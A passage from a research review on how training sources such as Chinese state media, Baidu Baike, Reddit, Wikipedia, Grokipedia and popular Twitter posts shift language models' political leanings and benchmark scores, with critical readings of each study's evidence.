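| Elections | (−0.27) | −0.33 |
| Protest and petitions | −0.66 | (−0.09) |
| Surveillance | (0.09) | 0.73 |
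| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | (0.50) |

The difference is large for the party and medium for democracy with both word lists. For the people the party praises, it is medium with the propaganda words and large with the general dictionary. The claim that Baidu Baike makes surveillance look better depends on the general dictionary. For dissidents, the two lists give opposite results. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people to give their names clear associations. Of the 18 they checked, two thirds had more links from Wikipedia pages than from Baidu Baike pages, even though Wikipedia is far smaller. Censorship by omission may therefore leave a model with weak associations for a dissident's name rather than negative ones.

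The researchers then tested whether these associations affect a practical task. They labelled about 5,000 Chinese news headlines as positive, negative or neutral and trained classifiers on the positive and negative ones. The classifiers differed only in their embeddings. On a separate set of headlines, classifiers with Baidu Baike's embeddings gave lower ratings than those with Wikipedia's to headlines about freedom, democracy and protest, and higher ratings to headlines about people the party praises. In one headline, Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. A Baidu Baike classifier labelled it negative, while the human labellers and the Wikipedia version of the classifier labelled it positive. Ratings of headlines about surveillance did not differ significantly.

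Overall accuracy was almost the same. The best type of classifier got 82.8% of headlines right with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. A developer who compared only accuracy would have slightly preferred the censored source and missed the political difference.

Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship. The encyclopedias also differ in size, authors and subjects, and censorship affects who chooses to write. Their comparison shows that a model can absorb the political differences between two sources, but it cannot show how much of the difference the review process caused.

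### Scripted news in a training corpus

Both researchers later joined a larger project on language models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports six studies that together trace government text from newspapers to chatbot answers.

The researchers began with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, by comparing the five-word sequences in each pair of documents. A similarity score of 0 means that two documents share no sequences, and 1 means that they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of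 pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs resulted from copying, either of one document by the other or of a common source by both, and the other assistant put the figure at 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, but was close to the overall rate for football and the weather. In the mixture formula, a source's weight depends on its share of the text on a subject, so scripted news could matter far more for questions about Chinese leaders than one would expect from its overall share.

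When Waight and colleagues searched for state text and Chinese Wikipedia text in the same way, state text was about 12 times as common. Wikipedia's text matched 0.13% of documents. Their higher figure of about 41 times is a less fair comparison because it counts state text copied on any site but only the Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site, leaving out copies elsewhere.

Most of the matches came from sites with no obvious link to the government, so a filter that blocked government sites would miss most of them. Only 12.2% were on a known government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Many matched pages combine several pieces of content, and most are not full reprints, so the 1.64% is the share of documents that contain some state wording, not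 the share of tokens. The researchers think that the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet explains more of the matches than direct copying of scripted articles does.

The matches also leave out a lot of government writing. Official government and court sites supply 1.65% of the Chinese documents, but matches on government and news sites together make up only about 0.2%, so at least seven eighths of the pages on official sites matched neither collection of articles.

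### Phrases that commercial models remember

To find out whether commercial models had also learned from state text, Waight and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised it. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state text from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced something close to the remaining ten. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from the rest of the corpus.

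This is good evidence that the models learned official wording, but weaker evidence about where they learned it, because many of the phrases are formulas that appear on all kinds of Chinese sites, such as "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era". The researchers also tested the models on randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripted articles. They expected very few completions and argue that any would suggest the models had seen whole articles. They report that the models could reproduce some of these passages.

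### Training a model on scripted news

To see whether such text can change a model's answers, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and gave separate copies continued pretraining on three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
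- ordinary web pages from CulturaX with little or no overlap with the state text, matched by length

The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. They then gave every version the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a copy trained without the extra Chinese text.

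After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. No difference between the models would give 50%, and the figure does not measure how much more favourable the answers were. Some changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, and the one trained on other state-controlled news answered that its system is a hybrid.

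The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Ordinary web pages did so even after the researchers excluded pages resembling the state text. People in China write these pages under censorship too, so this result could reflect the government's wider influence, national pride, or the effect of training an English-centred model on Chinese. Scripted articles had a larger effect than other news, which is the project's clearest evidence that the official wording itself matters, although the topic categories used for matching were broad.

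The effect was largest when the researchers asked questions in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, both of which share some written characters, and therefore some tokens, with Chinese. It was smaller in English. The main result also held for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model with more exposure to other languages. The effect shrank when the researchers did the post-training in Chinese instead of English, so later training can hide or undo some of it.

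The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's political answers, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is in commercial models. The 6,400 examples had at most 512 tokens each, or at most about 3.3 million in total, a tiny amount next to a full training corpus. But the model was trained on them last, with nothing else mixed in, and recent text tends to influence models more. In ordinary pretraining, scripted news would be a small part of a mixture, and other text on the same subjects would compete with it. An experiment that made state text 1.64% of the training data from the start, and compared the result with a model trained without it, would be much closer to how commercial models are trained, but far more expensive.

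### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state text, they should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which was which. The assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce.

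The researchers repeated the comparison in 2024 with more questions and with models as judges:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The larger model from each company had the larger gap. This fits the threshold account, in which larger models can learn from rarer text. But GPT-4o also differed from GPT-3.5 in training data and post-training, so its size may not be the reason.

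The gap also appeared with prompts from real users. The researchers used 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Judging from the researchers' hand-labelled sample, only about 1.7% of Chinese conversations in WildChat begin with a request about Chinese politics. Of those requests in the sample, nearly half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and 30% asked for information or an opinion.

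Comparing a model's answers across languages can't show which answer is distorted, and the answers could differ even without any scripted text. English text about China has its own slant, and a model trained on it might be unusually critical in English. Developers do much of their post-training in English, which could make a model more cautious or critical in that language. The language of a prompt might also lead a model to give the answer the user seems likely to prefer.

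The answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, suggest that a developer's own choices might matter much more. They were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the prompts, in both languages. Chinese law requires developers to control what their models say about politics, but DeepSeek probably also trained on more Chinese text, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the developer's decisions from that of the data either.

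### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last of the six studies extends the language comparison beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway. A government that controls the press in such a country influences much of the text in that language. The researchers gave four models 4,941 prompts about the countries, their leaders and their institutions, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

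In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the national-language answers were slightly more critical. The pattern mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, so the slant of English text can't fully explain it. There was no similar pattern in questions about the United States and China, which suggests that the models were not just more positive about everything in those national languages.

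This is still a correlation across 37 countries. Countries with a controlled press often differ from the others in wealth, in how much their people publish online, and in how well models handle their languages. Some of the pattern may also come from countries with a free press, where newspapers compete for readers and so have reason to print bad news about the government.

Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect, since the experiment shows that scripted text can cause it and the audits find the same pattern in commercial models. It is much less informative about the size of the effect, because none of the studies removes state text from a commercial model's training data to measure how much of the gap between languages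 disappears.

The original audits mostly used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since published a companion website with a replication on the newest models available at publication. They report that the results held for memorised phrases, for the comparison of Chinese and English prompts, and for the 37 countries.

### State media in other languages

Chinese has a great deal of text from sources other than state media, so state media should matter more in languages with less such text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* with WorldStateMedia, an open dataset of 118 million articles. They matched the web addresses of state-owned or state-funded outlets to pages in the training corpora FineWeb and FineWeb2. They used an existing database to label outlets as editorially controlled or independent, like the BBC.

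| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur corpus has only about 166,000 pages, so state media's 17.8% is about 30,000 pages. The database does not label the outlets behind the rest of the Uyghur state media pages. The label "controlled" also does not identify which government is in control. Since a change in 2025, it has also covered the US government's overseas broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, which has long reported critically on China's treatment of Uyghurs. The 17.8% therefore does not measure the share of Chinese government text.

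The 0.2% for Chinese does not contradict the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, because the two figures measure different things. WorldStateMedia counts pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied wording on any site. If official phrases spread as widely in other languages, counting only the outlets' own pages would greatly understate the outlets' influence there too.

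In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because independent outlets' share of all English pages fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, and state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 mainly to publishers opting out of web crawling, which independent outlets did far more often. A public broadcaster that blocks crawlers to protect its work can thus leave government-controlled outlets with a larger share of the news in training data, even if those outlets publish no more than before.

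The researchers gave four models state media articles as retrieved context, without training the models on them, and asked which country owned each of 251 disputed territories. In half of the 16 settings, the articles reduced agreement with the reference answers, while Wikipedia articles usually increased it. But the reference answers came from Wikipedia, which gave its articles an advantage.

### What Reddit and Wikipedia remove

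Commercial and volunteer-run platforms also decide what stays online. Reddit removes individual posts and sometimes whole communities. In June 2020 it banned about 2,000 communities, most of them inactive. One was r/The_Donald, a large forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Crawlers could not collect the banned communities' discussions after that, though older crawls may still contain them.

Wikipedia's rules exclude most personal advice, rumours and arguments that no reputable publisher has covered. Editors may not add their own research or experience, they need published sources for claims that others might challenge, and they are supposed to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. The content therefore depends heavily on which sources editors consider reliable. In 2017, English Wikipedia's editors decided that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable and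 restricted its use, although the newspaper's site was one of the ten largest in the corpus based on Reddit links.

Like Wikipedia, Baidu Baike restricts what editors may cite. The Chinese government backs Baidu Baike's list of acceptable sources for sensitive subjects, while Wikipedia's editors can debate their list in public and change it. Both kinds of rule could leave a model with a narrower set of views, written in a confident and impersonal style.

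These platforms probably have a weaker effect than state censorship. People whose posts Reddit removes can publish them elsewhere in English, where a crawler may find them, while the Chinese government can remove a view from every site in the country. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and is spoken mainly in one country. English-language Reddit produces a lot of text, but its users choose their own words, and English has more text than any other language. Wikipedia is more consistent, and in the smallest languages it may come close to meeting all three conditions.

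No published study appears to have measured how moderation on Reddit or Wikipedia changes a model's values. The research on China doesn't answer this question, because it compares text that a government wrote or approved with other text, whereas moderators mostly remove text. A direct test would train one model on a community's surviving comments and another on the same comments plus those that moderators removed. Using the same community for both would isolate the effect of removal. Researchers have already collected removed Reddit comments to study moderation, so this experiment is feasible.

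### Whether models recognise what a community values

If models absorbed the values of Reddit's communities, they might be able to predict which comments those communities like. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models distinguish comments with scores in the top 5% for their subreddit from comments in the bottom 70%. The 75,000 comments were split evenly between the two groups and came from 15 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians, r/legaladvice and r/socialism.

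The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, best prompt | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, told the subreddit and shown the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained on the task and given the same context | 0.71 |
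| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately on each community | 0.74 |

With simple prompts, the chatbot models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had rated highly. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often dismissed short jokes, swearing and references that only regular members would understand. It also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or lacked the detail that expert communities expect. The researchers suspect that post-training leads models to equate desirable with clean and polite. In their data, a comment's lack of toxicity did not predict its popularity.

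These results are evidence against the idea that a model trained on Reddit learns each community's norms in detail, but weaker evidence against a more general influence. A model could learn how Reddit users argue or give advice without being able to predict their votes, especially since web page text may not include each comment's score. Votes also depend on luck and timing, and even the models trained for the task did only moderately well. ModernBERT gained almost nothing from separate training on each community, although each separate version had only about a fifteenth as much data as the combined one.

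Goyal and colleagues tested assistants that had already been post-trained, so they can't tell whether the base models contained more information about these communities. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and tastes may have changed since. The researchers also left out every comment that had been deleted or removed, so VASTU tests what voters reward and doesn't cover what moderators remove.

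## Training a model further on one platform's text

Researchers can test a platform's influence more directly by training an existing model further on the platform's text. Waight and colleagues used this method, called continued pretraining, to test scripted news. Continued pretraining costs far less than training a new model. Researchers can also train copies of one model on different text, so that little besides the text can explain any differences between them.

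### Partisan Reddit and partisan news

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They trained separate copies on text from left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news outlets, or from left-leaning, non-political or right-leaning subreddits. Each Reddit collection had about 800,000 to 950,000 posts, or roughly 33 to 47 million tokens. They used a classifier to remove posts that seemed hateful, so any effect would have to come from fairly civil text.

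The researchers measured each model's politics with the political compass test, a set of 62 statements that gives an economic score (left to right) and a social score (liberal to conservative), both from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they showed it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". They had GPT-2 write a response to each statement and used another model to classify whether the response agreed with it.

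Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The most striking change came from left-leaning Reddit, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, moderately conservative, to −3.03, moderately liberal. Most of the other changes were small. Reddit had more effect on RoBERTa's social score, and news had more effect on its economic score:

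| Average change in RoBERTa | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Social score | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Economic score | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Feng and colleagues suspect that this reflects what people write about, since news outlets often cover the economy while political arguments on social media tend to be about cultural disputes. If so, the difference comes more from subject matter than from votes or moderation. The averages are also hard to interpret. The six-point change from left-leaning Reddit alone would make a simple average over the three Reddit collections 2.0, so the 1.60 may include changes in opposite directions that partly cancelled out.

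The researchers also split the text at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In most cases, the later text moved models further from the centre than the earlier text. The later Reddit collections were larger, more than twice as large for left-leaning subreddits. The difference in size probably doesn't explain the result, because in a separate test neither more text nor longer training made RoBERTa steadily more extreme.

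### Effects on hate-speech and misinformation detection

Feng and colleagues then trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy hardly differed, but the models did better or worse depending on whom the hate speech targeted:

| Target | Left Reddit | Right Reddit | Left news | Right news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.8 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.8 |
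| LGBTQ+ people | 90.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| White people | 85.1 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Men | 86.2 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, while right-leaning models are better at detecting it against white people and men. Their figures support this for minorities and white people. For men, the pattern holds only for the models trained on news. Among the Reddit models, the one trained on left-leaning text detected hate speech against men 2.5 points better than the one trained on right-leaning text.

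At detecting misinformation, the model trained on right-leaning Reddit was 86.0% accurate, compared with 87.8% for the model trained on left-leaning Reddit and 88.8% for the original RoBERTa. Left-leaning models were stricter about false claims from right-leaning outlets and more lenient towards outlets such as CNN, and right-leaning models did the reverse. A developer could therefore introduce a political slant into a moderation tool even if they never ask it about politics.

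These results show that partisan text can change a model's politics. They are less informative about Reddit, because the researchers chose subreddits for their politics, and a normal crawl would mix left, right and non-political communities. Both models are also very old. RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so its "opinion" is only which word it prefers to fill in a blank.

### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

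A recent experiment uses newer models and matches the subject matter more closely. For *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) collected political articles on the same 52,304 subjects from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. They trained separate copies of two Qwen3 models on each set.

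The researchers measured how often the models accepted arguments from simulated users with different political outlooks. Each user argued with the model for five turns. In one version of the test, users with different outlooks defended the same position. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it hurts workers, and a right-wing user because it expands the state. Before any further training, the models accepted left-wing users' arguments more often, even when the users defended the same position.

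After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users'. After training on Grokipedia, it accepted left-wing users' arguments 1.2 points less often than right-wing users'. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. The choice of encyclopedia could therefore remove most or all of a political preference, at least in this test.

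Matching the articles rules out differences in subject matter as an explanation. But the encyclopedias also differ in their authors, cited sources and style, and Grokipedia's author is a language model, Grok. Liu and colleagues found that models can pick up another model's political leaning even from answers to mathematics problems, so some of the effect could come from Grok's general influence on the text rather than from the political claims in the articles.

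### Short, popular posts on Twitter

Platforms also reward some posts with attention. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects models, using a million public posts written on Twitter (now X) between 2021 and 2023. One training set contained posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The control set contained posts with more than 100 tokens and no interactions. Each set was limited to about 1.22 million tokens because no more control text was available.

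The researchers trained four models on each set, going over the text three times: Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All four were finished assistants, so the researchers then repeated a small part of the post-training, using 5,000 example instructions. For Llama 3 8B, they also tried mixtures of the two sets:

| Share of popular posts | Reasoning | Long texts | Safety risk | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
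|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| 0% (control posts only) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 21.8 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 24.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 28.3 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 47.0 | 75.7 |

All scores run from 0 to 100. "Reasoning" is accuracy on school science questions when the model is asked to think step by step, and "long texts" measures how well it finds and combines information in a long input. For "safety risk", GPT-4o rated how far the model went along with harmful requests, so a higher score is worse. The last two columns come from a personality test in which the model chooses what to do in everyday situations, and aren't a clinical diagnosis.

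Reasoning fell steadily as the share of popular posts rose. The safety risk rose mostly between 20% and 50%, then levelled off. Psychopathy was lower at 50% than with no popular posts, then more than doubled at 80%.

The psychopathy score also rose a great deal without any popular posts. Training on the control posts raised it by 37.5 points, from 2.2 to 39.7, and replacing them with popular posts added another 36.0. The model in the first row had the same 5,000 instructions, so they can't explain the first increase. About half of the total change must have come from either the control posts or the disruption of further training.

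In the other three models, the psychopathy scores were much lower:

| Model | No training on posts | Control posts | Popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

All four models scored higher after training on popular posts than after training on control posts. If popularity and length made no difference, all four would still differ in the same direction by chance about one time in eight. Only Llama 3 8B changed dramatically, and Qwen3 4B scored far lower after training on either kind of post than before. The headline claim that popular posts make a model psychopathic therefore rests largely on one model.

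### Popularity or length?

The popular posts were short and the control posts were long, so either difference could be responsible. Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B again on posts selected by only one of the two criteria. The table gives the score after the short or popular posts minus the score after their long or unpopular counterparts:

| Criterion | Reasoning | Long texts | Safety risk |
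|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Popularity affected reasoning more than length did, while length had more than four times as much effect on safety as popularity. The comparison did not cover personality, so either could explain the higher psychopathy score.

Popular posts were also more negative in tone. A classifier gave them an average score of 0.175 for negative sentiment, compared with 0.058 for the control posts, and they contained more anger and more insults. Tone is a plausible way for engagement incentives to affect a model, since readers who reward angry posts increase the amount of anger in a sample of popular ones. To test this, researchers would have to compare angry and calm posts that were equally popular. Repetition is a less likely explanation, because the control set contained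 more duplicates.

In a revised version of the study, Xing and colleagues added two more comparisons for Llama 3 8B, using the same number of tokens from C4 and from randomly chosen Twitter posts:

| Text used for further training | Reasoning | Long texts | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Web pages from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
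| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Only about 3% of the posts in the original collection had more than 500 interactions, so a random sample contains few of them. Yet training on random posts produced about 70% of the gap between the control posts and the popular ones on long texts and on safety. Most of the damage on those two measures would therefore occur with ordinary Twitter posts, about half of which are short. The study's best evidence for a specific effect of engagement is on reasoning, where random posts did no more harm than web pages, but short, popular posts lowered scores by almost 10 points more.

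The researchers also tried defining junk without using popularity. GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into high-quality ones and junk, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about a perfect lifestyle. Its labels agreed with human judgements 76% of the time. The results were weaker and less consistent than with the popularity-based definition. Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score was 46.1 after training on junk and 25.8 after training on high-quality posts, but junk also made it more agreeable and less narcissistic. Its safety risk was almost the same after either set (84.4 and 83.8), far above the original 61.4. On reasoning, the model did as well after training on a mixture with only 20% high-quality posts as it did after training on no junk.

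To summarise the results for the four models, Xing and colleagues divide the average difference between the two sets by the spread among models, with a correction for the small sample. They call a result above 0.3 non-trivial, although that is usually considered small. Four models from two families are too few to show how the average language model would respond. In a further test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on science questions fell from 57.8% to 52.7% after training on the popular posts. But that test had no control posts, so further training of any kind could have caused the fall.

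### Attempts at repair

After training on popular posts, Llama 3 8B got 501 of 1,172 science questions wrong, and in about three quarters of those cases it answered without any reasoning. Short posts rarely contain step-by-step explanations, so the model may have learned to answer briefly more than it lost the ability to reason.

Xing and colleagues first tried to fix this without more training, by having the model revise its answers in response to criticism. When it criticised its own answers, it made even more errors. After six rounds of criticism from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, it skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did, though some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge.

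They then increased the post-training from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the popular posts. This helped, but did not restore the original scores:

| Distance from the original model | Before repair | After the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 20.0 points | 17.3 points |
| Long texts | 22.9 points | 9.0 points |
| Safety risk | 27.4 points | 17.4 points |

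Further training on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, or on the control posts, repaired less of the damage than training on more instructions. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deep and persistent. Their conclusion holds for the repairs they tried, but full restoration is a demanding standard, because the control posts alone had left the model 4 to 7 points worse on these tests. A commercial developer would also use much more post-training, including training on human preferences and training to refuse harmful requests. The repair experiments did not measure personality, so it is unknown whether more post-training would have reduced the psychopathy score.

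### What Reddit users upvote

Twitter's popular posts may be a poor guide to what becomes popular on other platforms. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024), Goyal, Lambert and colleagues examined 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022. They asked GPT-4o for up to three qualities that explained each comment's popularity, then grouped similar answers. Two people checked a sample and judged that 77% of the qualities it had named were present.

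Humour and relatability were the most widespread qualities. GPT-4o found humour in about half of the comments from 2016 and a third of those from 2022, and relatability in almost half in both years. In the 2016 sample, every subreddit's most popular comments included concise ones. Other valued qualities varied by community. Personal stories, for example, were not among them in r/legaladvice or r/science, where the rules discourage such stories.

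These labels come only from popular comments, so they can't show that humour earned the votes, because unpopular comments may contain just as many jokes. A second analysis compares popular comments with low-scoring ones, using the same cut-offs as VASTU. The researchers scored each comment for politeness, supportiveness and agreement, and combined the three into a measure of how prosocial it was. In most subreddits where the relationship was statistically significant (76% in 2016 and 82% in 2022), more prosocial comments were less likely to be highly upvoted.

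This is evidence against the idea that Reddit's votes would teach a model to be agreeable. If a model learned what voters reward, it might become funnier, blunter and more conversational. The effect might differ between communities. In VASTU, Goyal and colleagues tested an older model trained to predict scores across Reddit. It ranked a popular comment above an unpopular one only 59% of the time, which suggests that voters across the site only partly share the same tastes.

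Goyal and colleagues did not train a language model on the upvoted comments to see whether its values changed. A Reddit version of the Twitter experiment would train one copy of a model on highly upvoted comments and another on low-scoring replies of similar length from the same discussions. Using the same discussions would keep the topic constant, which Xing and colleagues did not do.

### From economics to other subjects

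Platform text often expresses views on only a few subjects, so its wider influence depends on whether a model extends those views to other subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested this in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* with 200 questions about economics. They wrote left-leaning and right-leaning answers in dry, academic prose and trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 on the two sets. This was post-training on examples written for the purpose, so the study is only an analogy for training on a platform's text.

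The models' answers moved in the expected direction on subjects that the examples never mentioned, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. They moved less on everyday matters such as holidays and food, and answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The models also came to associate political words with their literal meanings. When asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, for example, right-leaning models chose right more often.

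Putting five of the training examples in the prompt, without training the model on them, reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of it on other subjects. Training therefore did more than give the model a style to imitate. Style still mattered, because the shift was weaker when Graham and colleagues rewrote the same answers in a typical chatbot's voice. A model might similarly absorb less of a forum's politics from posts rewritten as exercises than from the original discussions, though the experiment did not test forum posts.

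The size of the effect depends on the test and the model. On an established set of survey questions, the model's partisan score started at 0.05 and moved only to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The effect was also smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model. "Balanced" economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right, which suggests either that the answers were less balanced than intended or that the original model was to the left of them.

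Graham and colleagues then mixed the economics examples with an equal number of neutral ones. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, which remained significant in all ten political and social categories, while the right-leaning model's shift remained significant in only two. Even a moderate amount of unrelated text can remove much of an effect, and ordinary pretraining contains far more unrelated text than this.

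### Limits of continued pretraining

As in the scripted-news experiment, the platform's text comes last, with little or no other text mixed in. If the 1.22 million tokens of popular posts were scattered through Olmo 3's main training mix, they would make up about one token in every 4.8 million, and their effect would probably be undetectable. Llama 3 8B was trained on them all together after its main training, and a single pass lowered its long-text score to 72.3, compared with 91.7 after the control posts.

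Mixing in a small amount of other text can weaken such effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared small models' internal activity before and after training on a narrow subject, and could recognise the subject from the difference. Adding one web text from C4 for every ten training examples made these traces much weaker, although in one model they never disappeared completely.

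The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. Xing and colleagues varied it for Llama 3 8B and compared the scores on long texts:

| Learning rate | Control posts | Popular posts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the usual rate | 91.9 | 87.6 | 4.3 |
| Usual rate | 89.7 | 71.0 | 18.7 |
| Ten times the usual rate | 40.3 | 11.6 | 28.7 |

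Every row used the same posts, so no single gap can be treated as the effect of popular posts. An experimenter can make a platform look almost harmless or highly damaging by changing a setting unrelated to the platform.

Continued pretraining experiments can also fail to detect a platform's influence. The Qwen3 model kept its preference for left-wing users' arguments after more training on Wikipedia. Wikipedia may still have helped create that preference, because the model had probably learned from it already and more of the same text had little to add. These experiments also used much less text than a large platform can supply. If Reddit made up 0.5% of a mix the size of Olmo 3's, it would contribute about 30 billion tokens, hundreds of times as many as any of Feng and colleagues' Reddit collections.

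Training a finished assistant on new text can also weaken what it learned in post-training. Training on web pages from C4 raised Llama 3 8B's safety risk by almost 14 points, though the pages presumably did not teach it to help with harmful requests. So a model that becomes less safe after training on a platform's posts may have picked up the platform's attitudes, lost some of its earlier safety training, or both.

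These experiments are most relevant to developers who update a finished model with recent posts or adapt it to one community. To estimate how a platform's share of the original corpus affects a model, researchers must change that share and pretrain the model again.

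## Adding, removing and reweighting sources before training

When researchers pretrain several models from scratch on corpora that differ in only one source, the models learn from that source alongside the rest of the data rather than at the end of training. Most of the groups that can afford such runs have tested their models for knowledge rather than values.

### Leaving out one source at a time

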